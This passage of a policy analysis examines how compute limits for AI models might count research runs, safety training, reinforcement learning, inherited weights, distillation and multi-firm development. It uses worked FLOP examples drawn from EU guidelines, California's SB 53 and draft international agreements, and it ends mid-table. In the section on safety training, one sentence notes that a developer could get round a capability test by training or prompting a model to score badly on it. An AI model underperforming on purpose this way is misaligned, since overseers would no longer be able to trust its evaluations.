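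Tracing the compute used to generate a dataset is harder when a developer generates it before planning the model that will use it, or mixes it into the training data of five different models. Counting all of that compute toward each model would fit a per-model limit, since each model benefited from the whole dataset, but adding the five totals together would then overstate the developer's work. Splitting the compute between the models would avoid the overcount but make each model appear to have used less. The parties can choose either method, provided that every developer uses the same one. Older datasets with no records would need an estimate or a cut-off date.

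The Commission kept the requirement, which its 30 per cent margin makes easier to meet. A limit with a tighter margin would depend much more on good logs.

### Abandoned runs and exploratory research

Excluding research and abandoned runs probably leaves out more compute than any other choice in the table. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of three companies' research and development compute spending that went to the final runs of released models. The share was 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024. For two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026, it was 12.3 per cent (Z.ai) and 22.6 per cent (MiniMax). MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model. The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models they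 never released.

These are shares of spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than large runs do. If OpenAI's other work ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18 per cent of the operations. Even then, the company's total research and development would have used nearly six times as much compute as the final runs alone. Some of the other work, such as generating synthetic data, would count under the Commission's rules, but Denain and Wu do not break that work down by activity.

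The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded branches because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues compare discarded branches to earlier research, which also informs a new model but is not counted in its total. The Commission exempts compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". That wording leaves unclear whether the exemption applies when an AI system designs an experiment, interprets the results and changes the next training run itself.

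There are good practical reasons for these exclusions. An experiment may inform several models or none, and counting it in full for each would be arbitrary. A limit that covered failures would also penalise a developer for a faulty chip. But critics of the Forum's brief argue that its exclusions let developers leave substantial parts of the development process uncounted, and a limit would make this worse. A developer that cannot exceed the limit on one run can still use as much compute as it likes to work out how best to use the permitted amount.

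The exclusion is hardest to defend when a developer trains several candidates and picks one. If it trained ten versions of a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and released the best, it could declare only 9 × 10^24 of the 9 × 10^25 FLOP it used. The Commission's reason for counting all 100 samples applies here too, because the developer could not have selected the best version without training the other nine. Ten full-size runs would be an expensive way to improve a model today, but a limit that ruled out one larger run would make them more attractive.

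Restarts raise a smaller version of the same problem. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training so they can return to one if something fails. If a run fails 60 per cent of the way through and resumes from the 50 per cent mark, the results of the operations in between are discarded. The hardware method counts those operations unless the developer subtracts the hours spent on them, while the architecture method leaves them out if the developer enters only the planned number of tokens.

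An agreement could count every run that began as a candidate for release and used more than, say, 1 per cent of the limit, with an allowance for documented hardware failures. Smaller experiments could stay out of the model's total, but developers should still list them and the compute they used, because an inspector cannot judge whether an unrecorded run was exploratory.

### Evaluations and safety training

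The case for exempting safety work is that, under a limit, it competes with all other work for compute. A developer near the limit could make room for more pre-training by cutting the stage that teaches its model to refuse dangerous requests. Microsoft raised a similar concern about thresholds in its submission, warning that adding the compute used for modifications to the original model's total could lead companies to avoid minor safety changes so that they stay below 10^25 FLOP.

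Much safety work falls outside the total without needing an exemption. Testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't change its weights, and the Commission excludes such testing as long as it is purely diagnostic. If the developer then trains on the failures found, the testing has contributed to the model and should count. Under the Frontier Model Forum's rules, a separate model that filters dangerous requests also falls outside the main model's total if the developer never trained the two together. In both cases an inspector can check what happened to the weights and doesn't have to ask why the developer did the work.

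Safety training changes the weights, so an exemption for it would depend on the training's purpose. Erben and colleagues advise against one because techniques meant to make a model safer often make it more capable too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences to guide training, can teach a model both to refuse harmful requests and to follow complicated instructions. Training logs for the two purposes look alike, and a single batch of data may serve both. The developer would label the work, and a limit would give it a strong incentive to classify as much of it as possible as safety training.

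A test of results would be easier to check than a test of purpose. Microsoft's submission describes one from a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A modified model could avoid repeating some safety duties if, among other conditions, it scored no higher than the original on leading tests of general ability. The same comparison could decide whether safety training is exempt from a limit. Microsoft asked for a looser version, in which the modified model would have to score no higher in only most categories. Under a limit, this would let a developer exempt training that greatly improved a model's programming, for example, as long as its scores in enough other categories did not rise. Developers could get around even the strict version by training or prompting the modified model to do badly on the tests.

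The available evidence suggests that counting safety training would use up little of a developer's compute limit. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, which covers much more than safety, took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1 per cent of its pre-training compute. Longer reinforcement learning for safety could use more. A small fixed allowance would address the incentive to cut safety training without creating an open-ended exemption. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, an extra 2 × 10^23 FLOP reserved for safety training would raise the effective limit by at most 2 per cent, even if a developer used the whole allowance for other training and mislabelled it.

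### The unequal value of a FLOP

Every rule so far treats a FLOP of reinforcement learning as equal to a FLOP of pre-training, but Epoch AI argues that the two can have very different effects. The difference hardly mattered when legislators drafted the AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Epoch AI's main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that received additional training in reasoning. The extra training probably took less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI thinks that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

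The example is suggestive, but it cannot establish an exchange rate because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1-high was based on GPT-4o, and the compute figures are guesses. o1-high also computes for longer when it answers, so training does not account for all of the gain. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives a cleaner comparison because the scores come from the same model during one reinforcement learning run. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps, which used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

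An agreement could give reinforcement learning a higher weight than pre-training. If each reinforcement learning operation counted five times, a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning would have a total of 1.8 × 10^25 instead of 10^25. But the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on how capable the model already is, the reward model and the tasks, so a weight that suited one developer would be wrong for another. The weight would also need revision whenever methods improved. A separate ceiling for reinforcement learning would remove the need for a weight but would require a clear boundary between training stages, which Erben and colleagues expect to become harder to draw.

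Equal counting is easier to check, and the parties could compensate for its weakness by declaring compute for each stage separately and lowering the limit if the share of reinforcement learning rose. When Epoch AI wrote, compute for reasoning training had been increasing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Starting from 10 per cent, reasoning training would overtake pre-training in about four to seven months at those rates. Growth that fast cannot continue once reasoning training takes up most of a developer's chips. There appears to be no published figure for its share at a leading developer in 2026.

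The choice between FLOP and chip-hours as the unit of the limit would also affect how much each kind of training counts. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5 to 20 per cent, because so much of it consists of generating answers. Their appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1 to 10 per cent. At the midpoints of the first two ranges, a FLOP of reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pre-training. A limit in chip-hours would therefore already give reinforcement learning about double weight. That extra weight would reflect its inefficiency, not its effect on the model, and would shrink as developers improved their software.

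None of the three rulebooks covers the computing that a finished model does for its users, but Erben and colleagues count the same kinds of computing when a developer uses them during training. Users could also make a model more capable after training, without adding to its total, by connecting it to other software.

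## Compute inherited from earlier models

Developers rarely train a model from scratch. They fine-tune existing models, combine several into one, or train a small model to imitate a large one. If a counting rule covers only the latest developer's compute, a model that took 10^25 FLOP in total to train can have a declared total of a few per cent of that. A rule that covers all the earlier compute as well is hard to apply because records are missing. Many developers don't disclose their compute, and training text now includes the output of other models.

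### Three rules for a family tree

A model's descent forms a graph in which each point is a training run and each arrow leads from one run to another that used its results. A run's ancestors are all the runs that lead to it along the arrows, directly or through other runs. The points must be runs rather than products because a developer may use an early stage of a product to make a second model, then use that model to finish the original product.

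If c is the compute of a run and T is the total that its developer declares, an agreement can choose between three rules:

- Inherit nothing: T = c
- Inherit everything: T = c + the compute of every ancestor, counting each ancestor once
- Inherit a fraction: T = c + f × the parent's total, where f is between 0 and 1

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and three other firms modify it in turn, each using 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how the rules apply to this chain when f is one half.

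| Stage | Compute added (FLOP) | Inherit nothing | Inherit half | Inherit everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| After firm 1 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 7.4 × 10^24 | 1.19 × 10^25 |
| After firm 2 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^24 | 1.48 × 10^25 |
| After firm 3 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 1.77 × 10^25 |

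Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, every stage complies if developers count no inherited compute, and every stage after the original exceeds the limit if they count all of it. Under the fractional rule, the declared total oddly falls each time somebody trains the model further, because each handover halves the compute counted so far and the new training doesn't make up the difference. Applying the same fraction to every ancestor, however distant, would stop the repeated halving, but the total would still drop at the first handover. There is also no obvious way to choose the fraction.

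If a model inherits all the compute used to train its parents, adding the parents' declared totals can count shared training runs twice. Suppose two firms each fine-tune the same base model and a third averages their weights, which takes almost no compute. If the base took 5 × 10^24 FLOP and each fine-tuning run took 10^24, the merged model's total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the two parents' totals of 6 × 10^24 gives 1.2 × 10^25, because it counts the base twice. Each model therefore needs a list of the runs behind it, with an identifier and a compute figure for each run, so that the next developer can remove duplicates.

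Inheritance is much easier to trace when a model starts from its parent's weights than when it learns from its parent's outputs. An inspector with access to both models' files can compare the starting weights with the parent's. Outputs may be ordinary text that has passed through several parties, and the weights of a model trained on them need not resemble the parent's at all.

### Reused weights

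Under the European Commission's guidelines, when a developer merges or averages existing weights, or starts training from them, the compute used to produce those weights counts toward the new model's cumulative total. The guidelines make no exception for weights that a developer downloads for free, although they exempt publicly accessible synthetic data. They don't address merged weights that share an earlier training run, but the natural reading is to count that run once, since its operations took place only once.

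The Commission treats a provider's own later versions of a model as the same model, so they don't need an inheritance rule. The model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities and includes all further development by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, before and after release. A provider whose first estimate is below 10^25 FLOP is expected to keep monitoring the model's compute throughout that lifecycle and to notify the Commission if the model will pass the threshold. This goes further than the wording of the AI Act, which counts compute only up to deployment.

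The guidelines are less clear about versions that branch from a common base. Suppose a provider spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and then makes four specialised versions, each with another 5 × 10^23. Including the shared pre-training, each version took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but the whole family took 1.1 × 10^25. Treating the family as one model suggests using the larger figure. The Commission's general rule, under which compute counts if it contributed to the model's capabilities, suggests using the smaller one, because training a medical version, for example, adds nothing to the capabilities of a programming version. For a limit on each model, it makes more sense to count only the compute in that model's own line of descent.

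Counting inherited compute does little to address model expansion, in which a developer uses a small model's trained weights as part of a larger model and then trains the result. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects experiments in which expansion saved 20 to 76 per cent of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. In one comparison, the expanded model reached the same performance with about half the compute, and training the small model accounted for only 1 per cent of the total. If training from scratch would have taken 10^25 FLOP, the expanded model's total would be about 5 × 10^24 whether or not it included the small model's compute.

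Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose a lower threshold for expanded models. In the EU it would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest savings. The lower threshold corrects for the efficiency of expansion, which is a different problem from operations missing from the count. Parties that made this correction for expansion would have to explain why they made none for other efficient methods. They could instead lower the limit for everyone as methods improve, without a separate adjustment for each technique.

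### The one-third rule

Different rules apply in the EU when an outside firm modifies a model. The Commission regards the modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. The Commission uses a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would include minor changes to large models and exclude major changes to small ones. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion.

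A firm that passes the one-third threshold takes on a provider's duties, but its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified model does too, and the firm must notify the Commission.

None of the three firms in the chain passes one third. The first firm uses 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 32 per cent of the original model's compute. The second firm uses 24 per cent of the compute of the model it received, and the third uses 20 per cent. If the original provider had done the same work itself, it would have had to notify the Commission, because the total passes 10^25 FLOP during the first modification.

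Under the guidelines, the finished model has a cumulative total of 1.77 × 10^25 FLOP, because the compute used to produce reused weights counts. The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could decide that a smaller modification had changed the model significantly. But the guidelines don't specify whether to add together modifications by successive firms, or who must notify the Commission when a firm that doesn't count as a model's provider takes it past 10^25 FLOP.

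They also leave unclear which model is the "original" for the second and third firms. If it is the model each firm received, every firm in a chain can add just under a third of that model's total compute without meeting the criterion, and eight such modifications would bring the total to almost ten times the first model's compute. If it is always the first model and modifications accumulate, the second firm takes the chain well past the criterion, because the first two modifications together equal 64 per cent of the first model's compute.

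A modifier that doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it has to use a fixed fallback, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. For the chain's original model, the fallback would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a ninetieth of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that applies when the modifier knows the true figure. All three firms would exceed the fallback. This gives modifiers a good reason to obtain the true figure, and a limit could create a similar incentive by assigning a high default total to any parent model without records.

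One third may also be too high to catch important changes. The law firm DLA Piper reports that it has seen institutions rapidly change a model's capabilities by fine-tuning it with far less than a third of its original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a threshold of 15 per cent, but they use it to determine whether the fine-tuning compute counts at all, not whether the modifier becomes a provider. They wrote their rule for a US executive order that is no longer in force.

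They derive the figure from a scaling law in which a model's error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.15. Error varies by about 1 per cent for other reasons, so they require a fall of 2 per cent to be reasonably sure that training has improved the model. For that, compute must grow by a factor of (1/0.98)^(1/0.15), or 1.144. This is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15 per cent.

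This calculation treats fine-tuning like additional pre-training, but reinforcement learning can achieve far more than pre-training with the same compute. Epoch AI guesses that o1-high's reasoning training used less than 10 per cent of its presumed base model's compute, an amount that would fall below the cut-off. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute. Their rule does add up successive rounds of fine-tuning, which the Commission's criterion doesn't clearly do.

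A limit doesn't need either percentage. Each firm could add its own compute to the total it inherits, and a firm whose run would exceed the limit would have to stop. In the chain, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would leave 10^24 for later training, so the first firm could add about 11 per cent to the original model's compute and the others could add nothing. If the original developer gave the same weights to all three firms separately, each could add 10^24 to its own version. The parties would have to ensure that a reliable compute record accompanied the weights.

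### California's definition

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law's threshold of 10^26 operations is cumulative. The total starts with the compute for the first training run. It also includes the compute for later changes that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model, such as reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and any other modification that is "material".

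The definition refers to "the developer", which makes the total unclear when several firms modify a model. Suppose the original run took 6 × 10^25 operations and two firms in turn added 2.9 × 10^25 each. Counting the original run and the second firm's work gives 8.9 × 10^25, below the threshold. Adding the first firm's modification gives 1.18 × 10^26, above it. A literal reading favours the lower total, although that would leave out training that is part of the finished model. An agreement that borrowed the definition could count modifications by any developer and specify how much compute makes a modification "material".

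The definition still covers more than the vetoed SB 1047 would have. As Pistillo and Villalobos point out, that bill would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 2.9 × 10^25 would have met neither of the bill's tests.

### Teachers and students

In distillation, a student model usually learns to match a teacher model's logits, the scores the teacher assigns to each possible next token. These scores carry more information than the single token the teacher outputs. Developers and regulators also use "distillation" more loosely to mean training on a teacher's written answers.

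Epoch AI identifies three places where distillation uses compute: training the teacher, running it to produce the logits and training the student. Training the student can take little compute compared with training the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities while using 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the compute. Distillation is now common among leading developers. Meta, for instance, distilled the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

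Published explanations of the EU rule are inconsistent. DLA Piper's commentary on the guidelines states that the original model's compute must be taken into account for distilled and quantised versions of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. (Quantised versions store the weights in a shorter number format.) That reading is reasonable for quantised models, which reuse the original weights, but the final guidelines contradict it for distilled models. They list "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" among the compute that providers need not include in the cumulative total. The narrower definition of training compute, which applies to models without systemic risk, also excludes the teacher's training, because that training doesn't directly update the student's weights.

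The exclusion covers only the compute used to train the teacher. Compute used to run the teacher to generate private training data still counts, and compute used to produce its logits probably does too under the Commission's general rule.

The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so a provider's own student could count as a later version of the teacher. Like the exclusion for auxiliary models, the distillation exclusion applies even when the teacher and the student are the same model. Read literally, it could let a provider leave out a model's pre-training compute by training that model on its own outputs. A similar conflict arises when a student starts from some of the teacher's weights, because the rule on reused weights would include compute that the distillation exclusion leaves out. Here too, an agreement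 should give priority to the rules on weights.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count the teacher model's compute. They argue that a developer should count everything that goes into a project, including purchases, partnerships and work that doesn't directly train the final model. If a developer pays to query another company's model and doesn't know the compute involved, it can estimate the amount from the price. They would also require the developer to justify each estimate and exemption in an itemised report, so that an auditor can check them.

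The difference can decide whether a student model complies. Suppose a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters was trained on 60 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A student with 70 billion parameters is then trained on the teacher's logits for 12 trillion tokens. Running the teacher takes 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the student takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Counting rule | Student's training | Running the teacher | Teacher's training | Student's total (FLOP) |
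|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's run only | Yes | No | No | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes | No | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| Casper and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8.2 × 10^25 |

The student is just under 10^25 FLOP by the Commission's rules and more than eight times over it if the teacher's training counts.

The proposal for international rules that weights operations by number format goes further and would require developers to trace everything that contributed to a run back to before September 2021. This includes base models, models that may have generated some of the training data, and any earlier models that contributed to those. A developer could stop tracing only if all the inputs were random numbers or data that demonstrably existed before that date.

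Such a rule leaves few gaps, but it would be very hard to apply to data from the web. If a collection of web pages contained text from five models, each trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, everyone who trained on it would inherit 10^26 FLOP. A small research model and a leading commercial one could both exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP before their own training began. An inspector could then learn little from the totals about who had done the most training. Developers would also need to know which models generated which pages, and this is often unknown.

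### DeepSeek and the cost of a teacher

Casper and colleagues use the Chinese company DeepSeek to show how leaving out a teacher model can understate the cost of the model it helped train. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but it had improved V3 with the help of R1, a more powerful model whose cost it had not disclosed. They conclude that the true cost of V3 was much greater.

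Later figures weaken this example. In a September 2025 article in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at about $294,000, not counting its base model, the pre-trained version of V3. R1 was therefore built on V3's pre-training and then served as a teacher for the finished V3. If each run counts once, R1 adds only about 5 per cent to V3's reported cost. Given the new figure, outside estimates that put the reinforcement learning behind R1 at about a fifth of pre-training compute also appear too high.

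DeepSeek's models also show why developers shouldn't simply add parents' totals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1. Adding them gives 7 × 10^24, but R1's total already includes V3's pre-training, so the two models together took roughly 4 × 10^24. Casper and colleagues' general point still holds for a teacher that doesn't share the student's pre-training, such as the one in the table.

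Distillation without the teacher's permission is harder to count. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens and the model had 200 billion active parameters, generating them would have taken about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is roughly a thousandth of a limit of 10^25 FLOP, so counting the generated data would hardly affect the student's total. Counting the teacher's training could affect it greatly, but the student's developer wouldn't know the figure, and nobody would ask for it unless the developer admitted to the distillation. Controlling access to the teacher seems a better remedy than a counting rule.

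### Adjusting the limit for distilled models

Pistillo and Villalobos offer two other ways to deal with model reuse, their term for distillation and related techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained agent demonstrates a task to a student agent, which may eventually outperform its teacher. Reincarnation uses previously trained agents to train a new one quickly. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that these methods can cut the compute needed for a given ability by up to about a factor of ten.

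One of their proposals would lower the threshold tenfold for models made this way, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU. The evidence for a factor of ten is mixed. A kickstarted agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, and reincarnated agents used 10 to 15 times less compute to match their predecessors but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass them. These results may not carry over to language models. Several of the language-model examples compare the student with its teacher. TinyBERT, for instance, is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, but this is a difference in size, not a measured saving in compute.

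It is more useful to compare a distilled model with an equally capable model that had no teacher. In the experiment Pistillo and Villalobos chart, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute, a factor of 2.5. They acknowledge that most of their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings. A tenfold adjustment would therefore be a weak basis for prohibiting a training run, although it might be acceptable for deciding which models to examine more closely.

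They also propose regulating any student whose teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. This closes an important gap in a threshold that applies only to models on the market. The rule matters less under a training limit, because training the teacher would already be a breach, whether or not it was released. The exceptions are teachers trained before the agreement or in countries outside it, and an agreement could restrict distillation from both.

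The remaining case is a teacher that complies with the limit. Suppose a developer trains a series of models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, and every model learns from the one before. All the runs are below 10^25, but the models may keep improving. If each model inherited all of its teacher's compute, the second would have a total of at least 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and be prohibited, which would in effect ban distillation between large models. A less severe rule would count the compute used to run the teacher, but not to train it, toward the student's total, and would require the developer to name the teacher. The teacher's training would still count toward any separate limit on the developer as a whole. This seems a better default than full inheritance because outputs are hard to trace, but it means a student can be more capable than its total suggests.

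### Models that predate an agreement

An agreement also has to decide how to treat existing models, many of which anyone can download. Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute used to produce open models and datasets that a developer obtains from others for free. They argue that this compute is often impossible to determine. They also regard open resources as a baseline, since anyone can obtain the capabilities they offer without effort.

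The exemption could allow a developer to publish a partly finished model and then build on it without counting the first stage. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest a look-back period. If the same developer released the resource within, for example, six months before it began developing the new model, the compute used to create that resource would still count. They define a developer to include formal partners, so two companies with a contract couldn't avoid the rule by dividing the work.

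Under a limit, the look-back period would only delay the problem. A developer could publish a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, wait seven months and start its successor's count at zero. Companies with no formal partnership wouldn't have to wait. If every firm in the earlier chain published its weights, each could declare only its own 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the cumulative training compute for the last model was 1.77 × 10^25 FLOP.

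The argument about a floor doesn't solve this. Nobody gains an advantage from a model that everyone already has, but a limit is meant to stop developers from building something more capable on top of it. The parties could exempt only weights released before a fixed date, such as the day they announced negotiations. Developers who built on any later release would have to count its training compute, whoever published it.

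Counting all inherited compute would be too strict for models trained before the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Under a limit at that level, nobody could train any of those models further, even to correct a dangerous fault, because their inherited totals would already exceed the limit.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement that handles inherited compute with a separate limit on post-training. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training would include any training of a model created before the agreement took effect. They reason that governments can't stop people from using weights that are already public but can prevent large modifications. Runs above 10^22 FLOP but below the prohibited levels would need written approval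 from US and Chinese inspectors at the training site.

DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the ceiling would permit further training equal to 2.5 per cent of that, or about 10^23 FLOP. Further training would have to exceed 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pass the Commission's one-third criterion. The ceiling would also prohibit repeating the reinforcement learning behind R1, whether that took a fifth of V3's estimated pre-training compute (6 × 10^23 FLOP) or a twentieth (1.5 × 10^23 FLOP).

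A big advantage of the separate ceiling is that nobody needs to know how much compute went into the old model. Its main weakness is that the draft applies it to each run and doesn't clearly require successive runs on the same weights to be added up. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each be below the ceiling but would total 9 × 10^23. Inspectors could refuse to approve these runs because each is above 10^22 FLOP, but a series of runs below that threshold would need no approval. The same gap affects new models, because the draft appears to allow 10^24 FLOP of pre-training followed by a separate post-training run of 10^23. Counting all training applied to the same line of weights since the agreement began would fix both problems.

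Some ways of reusing old weights are also difficult to classify. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's weights through learning or search, so merging two old models by simply averaging their weights might not qualify. Merging uses too little compute for any ceiling to restrict it, so the agreement could require separate approval for it. If a developer expands an old model, it is unclear whether the ceiling is 10^23 FLOP, because the run continues training an old model, or 10^24, because the result is a new one. Applying the lower ceiling to every run that starts from pre-agreement weights would resolve this uncertainty.

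The draft doesn't add a teacher's compute to a student's total, so a new model could learn from the outputs of an old one that took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Inspectors could still intervene under other rules, which would require developers to submit their training code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP and to use only approved techniques in those runs. The draft's definition of AI methods includes data generation, so the parties could leave distillation from large pre-agreement models off the approved list. Inspectors would then have to recognise a teacher's outputs in the data, but they wouldn't need to know how much compute the teacher had used.

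## Adding totals across models, developers and time

A limit on each model leaves a developer free to train as many models as it likes. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and a developer trains three separate models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each. All three comply, although the developer has used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total. This may be acceptable if the parties only want to prevent any one model from becoming too capable, but if they want to slow AI development as a whole, they also need to limit the total compute each developer or state uses.

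### What the limit applies to

A limit can apply to a training run, a model, a family of models built on the same base, a developer or a state. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits runs. Its definition of a run includes large-scale hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many models to find the best settings, so the trials in one search appear to count together. But the article on training sets no limit on total compute for a developer, a state or a year. States promise not to carry out runs above 10^24 FLOP or permit them within their jurisdiction. This makes states responsible for every run without limiting the number of runs. A hundred runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP would add up to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and all of them would comply if inspectors approved them.

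The table compares the developer of three separate models with a second developer, which pre-trains one base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 10^24 FLOP to make each of three variants of it.

| Object of the limit | Three separate models (FLOP) | Three variants of one base (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 8.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Largest model total | 8.0 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 |
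| Largest family total | 8.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Developer's total | 2.4 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^24 |

If the limit applies to families, the second developer has the larger total, even though the first has used far more compute. A state with only these two developers would have a total of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The same limit is therefore much stricter for a state than for a run, so the parties have to decide what the limit applies to and how high to set it at the same time.

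Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate model families or developers, because two models that differ only by a little fine-tuning often behave alike. They don't propose a way to draw the boundary. A limit on a family's total compute could restrict harmless work. With a base of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a limit of 10^25, a developer could make ten variants using 10^23 FLOP each, but an eleventh would breach the limit even if it only adapted the model to another language.

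### When splitting matters

Splitting a compute budget usually produces weaker models. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used for their fine-tuning cut-off, splitting 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP equally among three models would give each an error about 18 per cent higher than that of a single model trained with the full budget. The law's exponent is about 0.15, and 3^0.15 is about 1.18. If the developer uses the three models separately, a per-model limit has had its intended effect.

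Combining the models could recover some of the lost capability. If the developer merges the models' weights, the merged model's total is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP under the European Commission's rule on reused weights. But the developer could keep the weights separate and use software to combine the models' answers. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes an experiment with this approach, called a mixture of agents, in which language models receive one another's answers along with the user's question. Six openly accessible models combined this way scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test that closely tracks people's preferences between chatbots. Each of the six was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and Harned finds it unclear how compute thresholds would treat the combination.

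The result shows that the largest component's training-compute total can understate what a combined system can do, but it covers one benchmark and dates from 2024. It doesn't show that six models can match a single model trained with their combined compute, which is the comparison that matters for a limit.

An agreement could address this by applying the limit to systems as well as models. Casper and colleagues define an AI system as one or more models combined with other software to perform a task. If one developer trains several models to work together, or offers them as a single product, the system's total could include every run used to train them. The three models would then total 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Most ordinary products would be unaffected, since adding a small speech model to a large language model barely changes the total. The rule would not cover systems that users assemble from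 different developers' models after release. The parties could account for those systems only by setting a lower limit on each model.

### Shared bases and double counting

Adding up model totals can greatly overstate a developer's compute. The three variants in the table have totals of 7 × 10^24 FLOP each, which sum to 2.1 × 10^25, but the developer used only 9 × 10^24. The sum includes the base three times. If a developer makes n variants from a base that took b FLOP, and adds a FLOP of training to each, the two figures are:

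- Sum of the model totals: n × (b + a)
- Compute the developer used: b + n × a

The sum is too high by (n − 1) × b, so the error grows with each new variant. With ten variants, the model totals would add up to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, but the developer would have used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The sum can also be too low, because model totals leave out work that doesn't belong to any finished model. A developer with one model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and abandoned runs totaling 5 × 10^24 has used 1.3 × 10^25, but its only model total is 8 × 10^24. A developer's total should therefore count each of its runs once, including runs that never led to a release. The list of runs needed to trace inherited compute could also be used to calculate this total.

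Inherited compute belongs in a model's total but not in the total of the developer who inherits it. Suppose one firm uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a base model, and three others each use 10^24 FLOP to make a variant of it. Together, the four firms use 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the three later firms also added the inherited 6 × 10^24 to their developer totals, the four totals would sum to 2.7 × 10^25, three times the compute the firms actually used.

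### Joint development

When several companies train a model together, an agreement can count all the compute toward each partner's total, divide it by share, or assign it all to a lead partner. Suppose three companies train one model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, of which Company A supplies half, Company B a third and Company C a sixth.

| Rule | Company A | Company B | Company C | Sum (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
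| Full attribution | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
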